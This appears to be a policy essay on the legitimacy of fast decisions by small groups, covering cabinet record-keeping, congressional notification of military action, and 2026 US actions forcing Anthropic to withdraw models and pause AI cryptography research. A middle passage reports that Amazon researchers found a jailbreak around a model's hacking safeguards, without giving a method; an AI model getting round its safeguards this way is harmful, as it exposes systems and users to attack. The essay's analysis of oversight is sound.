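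Blair could have used a committee without losing much time. His government held 46 ministerial meetings on terrorism and the war in Afghanistan in the four months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when events were moving faster than they later did over Iraq. The arrangements for Iraq also left no one at the centre to insist on wider discussion. Better Government Initiative's *The Chilcot Report* (2016) notes that Blair's foreign policy adviser took instructions on how to conduct business from Blair's chief of staff. The cabinet secretary, whose duty is to the whole Cabinet, was busy with public service reform at Blair's request.

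### Do private talks produce more candour?

Andrew Turnbull, cabinet secretary from 2002 to 2005, rejected the label "sofa government". He told the Iraq Inquiry that Blair's group was a professional forum that included the right people, though perhaps it should also have included Clare Short, the international development secretary. Hoon said Blair was so worried about leaks that he did not normally expect the Cabinet to make key decisions. When Straw vetoed the release of Cabinet minutes about Iraq in 2009, he wrote that ministers would not dissent freely if they feared having to answer personally for opinions the government later rejected.

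Straw was defending the secrecy of minutes, so his argument does not justify failing to take them. The argument also weakens over time. The Iraq Inquiry published the records of five Cabinet discussions in 2016, including those of 13 and 17 March 2003.

Tony Blair's group discussed Iraq in private, but this did not lead its members to challenge each other much. Neither the government's intelligence committee nor its policymakers ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had banned weapons. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary who was still in the Cabinet, thought Iraq probably had none that could strike a city. He was not in Blair's group, and the Iraq inquiry thought including him could have made the others defend their assumptions. They might still have chosen war, since Blair said most of the Cabinet agreed with him.

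The concern about leaks is a reasonable basis for telling only the few ministers who need to know when an attack will start, but it is a poor reason to withhold legal advice from ministers whom Blair was asking to approve a war.

### Missing minutes and deleted messages

Japan's nuclear emergency headquarters, which included Naoto Kan's entire cabinet, approved the evacuation around Fukushima and bans on food from the area. In January 2012, the nuclear regulator admitted that it had kept no minutes of the headquarters' meetings, according to AFP's *No record of Japan nuclear disaster meetings*. Japan Press Weekly reports that the headquarters for the wider disaster and the team supporting victims had kept none either.

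Yukio Edano, by then the industry minister, apologised. *Japan Task Force Kept No Records Of Nuclear Crisis Response* (Kubota and Saoshiro, 2012) quotes the nuclear engineer Kenji Sumita, who accepted that a full log might have been difficult but said officials "could have taken simple memos". He also suspected they had something to hide. Confusion is enough to explain the lack of records in the first few days, but not in the months that followed. In March 2012 the government published summaries reconstructed from participants' notes and memories. They record that someone at the first meeting, on the evening of the earthquake, warned that the reactors might melt down, but they do not identify the speaker.

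The UK COVID-19 Inquiry had a different problem, because ministers and advisers had left a huge written record on their phones. It received about 250 of their WhatsApp conversations about lockdowns, face coverings and other policies. In April 2023 Hallett ordered the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and Cabinet, to hand over Boris Johnson's and his adviser Henry Cook's phone messages, and Johnson's diaries and 24 notebooks. The department refused to hand over material it considered "unambiguously irrelevant", which it said was about a third of the messages it had reviewed. It also argued that the order would set a precedent that could inhibit ministers and officials, according to the New Law Journal (2023).

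Dingemans and Garnham (2023), in *Cabinet Office v Chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, describe a passage in which Johnson and his advisers discussed how the police were enforcing COVID-19 rules at demonstrations after the murder of Sarah Everard. The Cabinet Office first marked the passage as irrelevant, then accepted that it was relevant. Johnson supported Hallett, the inquiry's chair, and offered to hand over his messages. On 6 July the two judges ruled against the government, finding that an order could be lawful even if it brought in some irrelevant documents. The department's mistake over the demonstrations is a good practical argument for the same result, since it shows why an organisation under investigation should not choose the evidence.

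Some messages no longer existed, so winning in court could not recover them. Worthy and Rosenbaum's *Government by WhatsApp?* lists among the losses about 5,000 of Johnson's messages from the early weeks of the pandemic, which he said his phone had somehow erased. Rishi Sunak said he had lost his when he changed phones, and Sturgeon had deleted hers. Vaughan Gething, the Welsh health minister, told colleagues in a group chat that he was deleting its messages because a freedom of information request could capture them. Martin Reynolds, who ran Johnson's private office, had set one group's messages to disappear. PoliticsHome reported that he told the inquiry he could not remember why but may have feared that colleagues would leak screenshots.

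Worthy and Rosenbaum also point out that chat apps preserve conversations that would once have taken place unrecorded in a corridor. WhatsApp groups may therefore be more useful to historians than informal face-to-face meetings, but they can be worse for the people making the decisions. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, blamed WhatsApp for a misunderstanding in March 2020 about how well tests worked on people without symptoms, because ministers and advisers had discussed the question there without formal written advice.

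Germany kept minutes of Merkel's conferences with the state premiers, but the chancellery wanted to keep them confidential. The Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* sued, and in 2022 the city's administrative court ordered the chancellery to release short minutes. The leaders had published their agreements straight after each conference, so people knew the rules but knew much less about which arguments had persuaded the premiers.

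### The Signal chat about Yemen

In March 2025 senior American officials used Signal, a commercial messaging app, to discuss air strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen. National security adviser Mike Waltz had accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, editor of *The Atlantic*, to the group. On 15 March, before the attack began, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth posted the strike times and aircraft types. *The Atlantic* later published the messages.

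In the messages, Vice President JD Vance said he thought the strikes were a mistake and suggested waiting a month. Hegseth answered that a delay risked a leak, which would make the government look indecisive. Stephen Miller, a senior White House aide, then wrote that, as he had heard it, the president had given a green light. Hegseth agreed, and the argument ended on the basis of one aide's recollection of what the president had said. A short written record of the president's decision could have shown whether he had settled the question.

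In December 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that Hegseth had the authority to declassify the information but had broken department policy by sending it from a personal phone over an unapproved app. If an enemy had intercepted it, American pilots could have been in danger. The report also found that the department had failed to keep the messages as the law required. Some had been deleted automatically, so investigators relied partly on the version published in *The Atlantic*. Hegseth declined an interview and replied in writing. The officials had avoided keeping a proper record but had not kept their discussion secret, which is supposed to be the reason for avoiding one.

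### Do people argue differently when someone is recording?

Kennedy's tapes, by contrast, are a nearly complete record of meetings whose participants mostly did not know they were being recorded. But Kennedy knew and could choose his words accordingly, and we cannot tell how his advisers would have spoken if they had known too.

The Federal Reserve provides better evidence. Its interest-rate committee had long taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, but most members did not know that the staff also kept transcripts until 1993, when the Fed agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals after the change. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) found that less experienced members came better prepared and used more figures, but joined less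 in the back-and-forth of debate. On balance, the researchers thought these members' contributions became more influential.

Central bankers meet on a timetable and have weeks to prepare, whereas a crisis group may have an hour. The crisis group would gain less from better preparation and could lose more if junior members kept quiet. A public transcript that names speakers is therefore riskier for a crisis group than a confidential note of the reasons for its decisions.

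### Cheap records, and when to open them

The most useful record takes two or three minutes to make. Before a meeting ends, an official can read out the decision, the main reasons, any objection and the name of the person who has to act, so that members can correct mistakes while they are still in the room. The official adds the time and a list of those present, then sends the note to absent ministers who share responsibility for the decision. An audio recording takes even less effort and lets an investigator check whether the note left out a disagreement, but everyone in the room should know they are being recorded.

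No minister will copy thousands of chat messages into an archive, and current British guidance lets officials record the substance of a conversation instead. But the guidance covers only "significant government information" and gives little help in identifying it. Hallett heard that it probably would not have required anyone to keep the WhatsApp messages her inquiry examined. A clearer rule would cover any message in which someone proposes, opposes or settles a policy, and would make a private secretary responsible for recording its substance. Scotland's government decided to stop using messaging apps for its business by spring 2025. That is easier to enforce, but it may lead some people to return to unrecorded conversations in person.

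Different readers need the record at different times. Ministers who share responsibility for a decision need it the same day, and before the decision if possible. An official inquiry should be able to see all of it on request, without the department removing what it considers irrelevant. The public should get the decision and the reasons as soon as publishing them would no longer endanger an operation, which for most pandemic rules means immediately. The names of those who argued each side can wait longer, and the Fed's five-year delay is a sensible starting point. British Cabinet papers normally stay closed for 20 years. The Iraq Inquiry published some after 13 years, but by then Blair had been out of office for nine, so voters could no longer hold him to account.

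## When are legislators and opposition leaders told?

Legislators can use minutes to judge a decision afterwards, but they can influence it only if they hear of it before it is made. In October 1962 President Kennedy told the leaders of Congress about the missiles in Cuba only after he had chosen a blockade. He met them at the White House at 5 p.m. on 22 October, two hours before he announced the blockade on television. The Miller Center's *Meeting with the Congressional Leadership on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) lists nine senators and four representatives, from both parties.

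### The senators who wanted an invasion

Kennedy told the leaders that he would start with a blockade and asked to hear any strong disagreement. Richard Russell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he could not stay silent "and live with myself". History News Network's *Cuban Missile Crisis, October 22* quotes the exchange from the White House tape. Russell wanted Kennedy to assemble an invasion force as fast as possible. He argued that Kennedy had already warned Moscow in September and that any delay would cost more American lives. Russell accepted that an invasion might lead to nuclear war, but thought the United States would have to take that risk some day and might never be in a better position to do so.

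Kennedy answered that an invasion needed 90,000 men, who would take several days to assemble, and that the Soviet crews might fire their missiles when the invasion came. He called this "one hell of a gamble". He also repeated his fear for Berlin and said the European allies would blame the United States if the city were lost. Russell replied that Berlin would always be a hostage.

William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had voiced misgivings about the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961, but this time he wanted an all-out invasion. He called the blockade the worst option because stopping a Soviet ship meant confronting the Soviet Union directly, whereas Cuba was not in the Warsaw Pact, Moscow's military alliance. Kennedy said that invading troops would have to shoot at about 8,000 Soviet personnel, which Moscow would find far more offensive than a stopped ship. He did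 not know that the Soviet force was actually several times larger and had nuclear weapons, which made his argument stronger.

Senator Leverett Saltonstall asked whether the blockade would be legal if the Organization of American States did not support it. According to McCone's record, published by the Office of the Historian, Kennedy said it probably would not be, but he would go ahead anyway. The meeting ended at 6.35 so he could prepare for his broadcast. The leaders had not changed his plan. The next morning ExComm discussed "Unity on the Home Front". The JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962) show that ExComm assigned members to brief Congress and the press on decisions it had already made.

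McCone went to see Russell that day and found him much less critical. The State Department's *Memorandum for the file, October 23* describes his attitude as "reserved approval". Russell still doubted that the blockade would work and favoured air strikes and an invasion, but he accepted the blockade because he expected it to lead to the removal of the missiles on American terms. McCone encouraged this by going through the speech with him and pointing out that Kennedy could now use force without another warning. Some ExComm members who supported an air strike had come to accept the blockade for the same reason.

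### Would earlier consultation have helped?

Consulting the leaders sooner might have made war more likely. If Russell and Fulbright had joined the discussion in the first days, when Kennedy himself still favoured an air strike, supporters of an attack would have gained two powerful committee chairmen as allies. Telling more people would also have made a leak, and therefore a hurried choice, more likely.

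The leaders might also have changed their minds if they had been given those days to think. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy (1969) wrote that his brother was upset after the meeting but later remarked that the leaders had reacted much as his own advisers had on the first Tuesday. This is partly true, but Russell had a night to think and still preferred an invasion. Nobody can know what effect a week would have had. The episode shows that legislators are not always more cautious than a president, so the case for consulting them has to rest on something else, such as their own mandate from the voters and their share of the responsibility for a war.

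Congress had also made its general view known before the crisis. Hulme (2021), in *Congress, the Cuba Resolution and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, notes that members had mentioned a blockade 72 times in speeches about Cuba in the preceding weeks. They had passed a joint resolution declaring the United States determined to prevent a threatening military build-up on the island, by force of arms if necessary. Kennedy cited it twice in his broadcast. Hulme concludes that there was little need to consult Congress because everyone knew it wanted strong action. But members passed the resolution without knowing that the missiles were there, and their general wish for strong action gave Kennedy no guidance on whether to choose a blockade or an invasion.

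### What counts as consultation?

Governments can involve legislators at four levels. They can give notice after action has begun, when legislators can only criticise, investigate or try to stop it. They can give notice after deciding but before acting. They can consult legislators, asking for advice while the decision is still open. Or they can seek consent, and go ahead only if the legislators agree.

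Leaders can easily present notifying legislators as consulting them. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973, requires a president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending American forces into hostilities, and to keep consulting while they are there. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* quotes a House of Representatives report that says consultation requires a decision to be still pending and the president to ask members for their advice, take part himself and make all the relevant information available. Kennedy took part, showed congressional leaders much of his evidence and invited objections, but he had chosen the blockade two days earlier, so by this definition he notified them rather than consulted them.

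### Eight people with a secret

A president can limit advance notice of covert action (operations abroad in which the government intends to hide its role) to eight members of Congress. This rule dates from 1980, the year of the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran. President Carter did not tell the intelligence committees about the attempt until it was over. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* reports that Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested telling fewer people in future, so that at least somebody responsible for oversight would know.

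The "Gang of Eight" are the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. To tell only these eight, a president must determine that extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests make it essential. Since 2010 the president has also had to give written reasons. Within 180 days, the president must give all members of both committees access to the information or explain to them why it is still being withheld. A president who tells nobody beforehand must inform the full committees afterwards "in timely fashion". Congress took this to mean within a few days, but President George H. W. Bush claimed a constitutional right to wait longer.

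The eight can't veto an operation, but they can object to the president in person. Peter Hoekstra, a senior Republican on the House committee, said he once got a policy changed by complaining. They can also try to cut off the money, because the CIA usually pays for new covert operations from a reserve that Congress refills each year. But for that they need the support of committee colleagues who don't know the operation exists.

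It is unclear whether the eight may tell the full committees. The sponsors of the 1980 law intended the eight to decide when to do so, under procedures that the committees would write, but the committees' rules do not appear to include any. Members who received such briefings said they followed procedures set by the executive branch. In 2006 Representative Jane Harman complained to President George W. Bush that members briefed on a secret surveillance programme "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the matter with colleagues on their committee.

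Critics therefore say the rule informs legislators without giving them real oversight. A legislator who hears a complicated plan once, with no lawyer to consult, can hardly tell whether it is legal or likely to work. Supporters answer that the rule protects the most sensitive operations while still involving Congress, and Carter's silence in 1980 shows that the alternative may be to tell no one. That is a good reason to keep the group small while an operation is under way, but not to deny its members a lawyer with a security clearance.

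### Privy Council terms

British ministers can brief opposition leaders in confidence on "Privy Council terms". The Privy Council is a body of advisers to the monarch that includes all cabinet ministers and the leaders of opposition parties. Its members swear an oath to keep secret the matters entrusted to them, and the Institute for Government explains that the briefings developed from this oath.

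No formal guidance governs these briefings. The Privy Council Office says in *Can I complain to the Privy Council about a Chartered Body?* that the government decides whether to offer a briefing, that anyone may decline, and that those who accept are understood to have agreed to keep the contents confidential. Asked in February 2025 which subjects ministers had covered in such briefings over the previous three years, the leader of the House of Commons, Lucy Powell (2025), replied in *Privy Council* that the government held no central record and that ministers decided case by case. British ministers can choose which opponents to brief, and Parliament has no list to check their choices against, whereas an American president must at least notify the eight congressional leaders of covert action and explain in writing why no one else was told.

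Accepting a secret briefing can also weaken an opposition leader. Suppose ministers plan a military raid and show her the intelligence behind it, which she finds weak. She can still oppose the raid, but only with arguments she could have made without the briefing, so she can't explain what worries her most. If she says nothing, people may assume the evidence convinced her. In a Canadian debate recorded by openparliament.ca (2024), an MP defended the Conservative leader for not having taken a secret briefing, arguing that once he did, he could "no longer speak openly about this".

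The difficulty is real, although the argument also suits politicians who would rather attack the government than learn something inconvenient. A coalition such as the one formed in 1940 gives opposition leaders a vote on decisions as well as access to secret information, but they are then no longer an opposition.

### Who knew about the strikes on Iran?

On 21 June 2025, American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites in Iran. President Trump announced the attack himself, so it was not covert action and the eight-leader rule did not apply. Ferris and Rimmer report in *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats* that presidents usually brief the eight leaders before a major military operation anyway.

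The two leading Republicans in Congress, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Senate majority leader John Thune, knew in advance about the 2025 strikes on Iran. Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader, received a call less than an hour before the strikes, telling him that military action was imminent but not naming the country. Officials tried several times to reach Hakeem Jeffries, the House minority leader, but spoke to him only afterwards. Mark Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees, also heard afterwards. Himes found out from social media, according to Connecticut Public's *Himes and CT delegation wait for answers on Iran bombing* (2025).

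Axios' *Jeffries fumes at Trump for blindsiding Congress on Iran strikes* (2025) reports that the Republicans who chaired the intelligence committees were briefed beforehand. Secrecy can't easily explain why Warner and Himes were treated differently, because they held the same kind of post and handled the same kind of secrets. The White House said that Trump had acted within his constitutional powers and had made the calls only as a courtesy. Johnson argued that the danger was too urgent to wait for Congress, while Jeffries said he had seen no evidence of an imminent threat. In *Leader Jeffries Statement on Trump Administration Canceling Congressional Briefing on Iran* (2025), three days after the attack, Jeffries complained that the administration had cancelled a House briefing and had still not briefed the eight.

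In January 2026 American forces bombed Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, without notice to Congress. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that telling members could have endangered the mission, and he briefed the congressional leaders known as the Gang of Eight two days later.

The Gang of Eight were told more before the war with Iran, which began on Saturday, 28 February 2026. Rubio and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, briefed them on Tuesday, 24 February. The Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack* (2026) says the session lasted an hour and Rubio telephoned again on Friday night, reaching seven of the eight. The Washington Post named Himes as the one he missed, but Semafor's sources said Himes did get a warning. The armed services committees were told only after the strikes had started.

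The Tuesday briefing came closer to consultation than anything in 2025. Johnson said officials had told the group that military action "may become necessary", so the decision may still have been open. Himes (2026) said he had warned Rubio at the briefing that a conflict with Iran could easily escalate. But Schumer complained that Congress lacked critical details about the scope and immediacy of the threat, and Trump does not appear to have taken part. Kennedy had met the leaders himself, though only after making up his mind.

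Trump did not ask Congress to authorise the war, according to *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (Gringlas, 2026). Congress learned little more once the fighting began, according to a letter published in June by the House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats (2026). In it, three senior Democrats, including Himes, said the administration had kept Congress uninformed for more than 15 weeks and demanded a briefing on the memorandum that the United States and Iran had just agreed. In Britain, Prime Minister Keir Starmer said Parliament would not vote on the country's military action because it had so far been defensive, PoliticsHome reported.

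### Where each case falls

| Level | Cases |
|---|---|
| Notice after the fact | The hostage rescue of 1980; the June 2025 strikes, for Jeffries, Warner and Himes; Venezuela in January 2026; the war of February 2026, for the armed services committees |
| Notice before | Kennedy's meeting in 1962; the June 2025 strikes, for the leading Republicans and, barely, Schumer; Rubio's calls on 27 February 2026; the minimum under the eight-leader rule |
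| Consultation | Rubio's briefing on 24 February 2026, in part |
| Consent | The laws of 1991 and 2002 that authorised force against Iraq |

The Cuba Resolution of 1962 falls somewhere below consent, because Congress declared its resolve without approving a particular action. A briefing on Privy Council terms could belong to any of the first three levels, since ministers choose when to give it.

A president needs more support in Congress if he asks before going to war. To win authorisation he needs a majority in each house. If he acts first and Congress passes a law ordering him to stop, he can veto it, and Congress then needs two-thirds of each house to override him. If every member votes, 34 of the 100 senators or 146 of the 435 representatives are enough to let the war continue. Consent does not guarantee a good decision, however. In 2002 Congress authorised a war over weapons that Iraq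 turned out not to have.

The War Powers Resolution requires a president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 in some circumstances, unless Congress has authorised the action. Presidents sent Congress 168 reports between 1975 and March 2017, but only one cited the clause that starts the 60-day clock. President Ford sent that report in 1975, after the operation to rescue the Mayaguez's crew was over.

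## What makes a fast AI decision by a few officials legitimate?

On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that year, officials and AI companies kept secret for months that AI was making rapid progress against the encryption that protects the internet. A few people handled each matter, and most of those affected had no part in it. Nothing like the 48-hour deadline for reporting military action to Congress applied in either case.

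### Four days from release to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards added because the company considered Mythos's hacking skills too dangerous for the general public. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that the government had not objected.

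Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the model's safeguards (a jailbreak) and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a White House call he had scheduled about something else. Officials on the call encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because hackers might use it against the financial system. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

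President Trump then directed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to act, and Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Most details of that Friday come from unnamed people on one side or the other. A US official described the two men's last conversation that day in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

| Friday, 12 June (Eastern time) | What happened | Whose account |
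|---|---|---|
| Early in the day | Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model | An administration official |
| 1 p.m. | The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models | A source at Anthropic |
| About 5.30 p.m. | The government sent a letter imposing export controls | Axios |
| That night | Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline; Lutnick told him that this was the goal | A US official |
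| About 10 p.m. | Users lost access | Axios |

Export controls limit what American companies may supply to foreigners. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, so the order covered citizens of allied countries and many of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic treated the order as an effective ban and shut off the models for everyone.

### Did Anthropic have a chance to act first?

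Officials presented the order as a last resort. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have been issued if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's reaction to the government's concerns.

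Anthropic's side says it had almost no warning. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that nobody in government had previously mentioned a national security threat. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic complained that the directive did not specify the government's concerns.

According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House disputes this and says it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that the company had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) also reports that suspicions about a China-linked group contributed to the June order. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never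 raised Chinese access to Mythos. Both statements can be true only if officials made the threat without explaining it. In any case, a threat about who was using Mythos was not a warning about a jailbreak in Fable, which Anthropic had not yet released.

The complaint about missing detail is only partly convincing. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Amodei argued in his calls with officials that it was narrow, so he knew at least one of their concerns. The complaint about time is stronger. The government reportedly told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or remove the models, but its own experts did not accept a fix until nearly three weeks later. That afternoon, Anthropic could therefore only choose between withdrawing the models voluntarily and waiting for an order.

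### When the experts came in

A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests "once it became apparent that the issue needed to be addressed". The statement doesn't make clear whether anyone finished a test before Lutnick sent the letter.

The experts' role afterwards is much clearer. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, where they dealt with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes. Both told Anthropic that its first changes were not good enough. The White House science office also took part, as did national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the Treasury's chief information officer, Sam Corcos. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behaviour line by line with government specialists. The agency heads gradually approved the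 changes, and the models returned on 1 July.

Outside specialists doubted that the order was necessary. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and said the researchers had found software flaws by asking questions that any defender would ask. Anthropic had given her the report, but her point doesn't depend on who showed it to her. Other experts told the government in an open letter that rival models had the same problem.

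The comparison with rival models is less decisive. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached Mythos's level, and the same jailbreak is more dangerous on a more capable model. Testers could have checked this by bypassing the safeguards on Fable and a weaker model and giving both the same hacking tasks. If both did equally well, withdrawing Fable would not have protected anyone.

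### The June order under the four tests

The government had legal authority over exports, but it used that authority to do more than control exports. Lutnick's reported remark suggests he meant to take the models away from Americans as well. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order that let companies volunteer their most advanced models for government vetting before release. Neither the export action nor the order gave the government a clear legal power to withdraw an unsafe model from the American market. Anthropic said the government should have that power, within a transparent process set out in statute.

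Americans had some representation, since they had elected Trump and he had chosen Lutnick and Bessent. Users abroad, whom the order formally excluded, had none. Their governments could do little until it was in force. Allies called for cooperation on safety standards at a G7 summit that month, and it was still uncertain on 1 July when their citizens would get the models back. Amazon and the other companies that called officials were heard before the decision. Amazon also develops its own AI models, so its interests were mixed.

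Amodei could object only to the officials who had made the decision, and users had no opportunity to object. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the law courts usually use to review government agencies, which makes a quick legal challenge difficult.

The order does poorly on accountability too. Officials explained it mostly in anonymous briefings, some emphasising the jailbreak, others Chinese access or Anthropic's attitude. All three may have mattered, but Congress or a court would find it hard to judge the decision without knowing which of them the government considered sufficient.

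### Secret weaknesses in encryption

The second episode began in the summer of 2026. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing unexpectedly fast on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

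The government asked the companies to pause cryptography research. According to Faisal (2026) in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied, but Reuters reported that all three had paused work, according to Constantin (2026) in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*.

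On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of current encryption (PBS News, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems*, 2026). The agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the newer methods were unaffected and that the public faced no immediate threat.

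| Who learned | When | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA and CAISI | From the summer | The companies' progress and, later, the weaknesses themselves |
| Eight technology companies, including the three developers | By 2 December | At least part of the findings, in private briefings |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | By 3 December | That the discovery was new and valid, from its American partner through classified channels |
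| The public | 2 December | That weaknesses existed |
| The public | 5 December | That Anthropic and OpenAI had found them |

Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) lists the other five companies as Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Microsoft and Oracle. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) gives the British agency's account.

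Neither VandeHei's account nor the companies' statement mentions anyone in Congress, so it is unclear whether any members knew before 2 December. The eight-leader rule did not apply, because it covers only covert action. A separate law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but officials could argue that asking companies to pause research is not an intelligence activity.

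The companies had agreed with the government on "what to disclose and when". Banks, hospitals and foreign governments that relied on the weakened encryption had no say in this, and could not object because they didn't know anything was being kept secret. Accountability will also be difficult, because Anthropic and OpenAI said they reported the weaknesses promptly but are withholding the exact dates of discovery. When journalists asked the British agency why the details were secret, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, referred them to the NSA.

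The request to pause needed no special legal authority, since companies may agree to stop their own research. But it was less voluntary than it looked, because the companies had seen in June what could happen to one that resisted the same administration. One person told Axios at the time that "companies will not screw with the White House."

### Do speed and secrecy justify a small group?

Urgency is a good reason to act before all the evidence is in, provided that officials can reverse the decision. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that a jailbreak allows serious attacks, which would do 100 units of harm for each day the model stays online. Withdrawing the model does 6 units of harm a day through lost use, whether or not the danger is real. Leaving it online has an expected harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10 units a day, so they should withdraw it even though the alarm is probably false.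 If testing then lowers the chance to 3 per cent, the expected harm of having it online falls to 3 units a day, and they should restore it.

The numbers are invented, but this kind of argument might justify taking Fable offline for a weekend on Amazon's word. It could justify keeping the model offline for nearly three weeks only if later tests confirmed the danger. CAISI and the NSA refused to accept the first fixes, which is some evidence that the tests did confirm it. The argument also doesn't explain why officials waited until after the release to examine a model they had known was coming.

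In December speed mattered less. The secret lasted for months, long enough to consult some legislators with security clearances without hurrying anyone.

Secrecy is much easier to justify in the December case, because publishing the mathematics would have helped attackers. But the NSA could warn that a problem existed without identifying the weaknesses, as it eventually did, and an earlier warning would have given organisations more time to change their systems. Delay also does irreversible harm, because a spy who copied encrypted messages in August can keep them until there is a way to read them. However, rivals learn from even a vague warning that there is something to find. The companies may also have needed part of the summer to check their results.

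The group did not manage the announcement well. On the day the NSA and eight companies called for urgent upgrades, three government bodies, including the NSA, said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. The statements were consistent, because a slow danger can still require immediate work, but nobody had explained that clearly, even though months of secrecy had given officials time to prepare a single explanation.

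### Elections, information and precedent

Defenders of the June order can point out that an elected president made the decision, whereas nobody had elected Amodei to decide how much risk the public should bear. Without government intervention, an even smaller and less accountable group would have chosen for everyone. This is the best argument for letting officials act, and it applies to December too, since the companies could have published or sold their findings.

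People abroad can still object that they never consented. No government can give every foreign user a vote on an emergency order, but officials could have warned allied governments before imposing the controls, or asked them to help test the model. American officials did tell their British counterparts about the encryption weaknesses, which gave Britain time to form its own view. Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office publicly agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

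Both groups also depended on companies for information. In June, Amazon and several other firms raised the alarm, and Anthropic provided much of the reassurance. The officials in New York had a similar problem in 2008, when they relied on bankers for estimates of AIG's losses. The NSA was better placed in December because it employs cryptographers who can check a mathematical argument, but it still needed the companies to tell it what unreleased models could do and how quickly they were improving.

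The NSA has its own conflict of interest. It protects American communications but also breaks foreign codes, so a weakness that endangers everyone else may be useful to it. That is a reason to include someone who speaks for the people using the encryption, though it doesn't show that the NSA delayed the warning because the weakness was useful.

Precedent is the most serious objection, because the effects of both decisions outlasted the emergencies. Anthropic's models came back, but by 13 June an official was saying that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration first. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold when Fable returned, and OpenAI had not been able to follow the talks that were setting the terms for its release. Customers abroad learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of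 Deutsche Bank warned that the cutoff would be bad for American technology firms if it proved more than temporary.

VandeHei reports that the NSA now examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) adds that the agency is considering sweeping limits on AI companies' cryptography research. According to Constantin, these could include requiring security clearances for researchers and giving the NSA a first look at findings. Such rules would last well beyond any one emergency, and Congress could, without seeing the secret mathematics, debate who should have these powers.

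## How could an emergency body for AI be built from these precedents?

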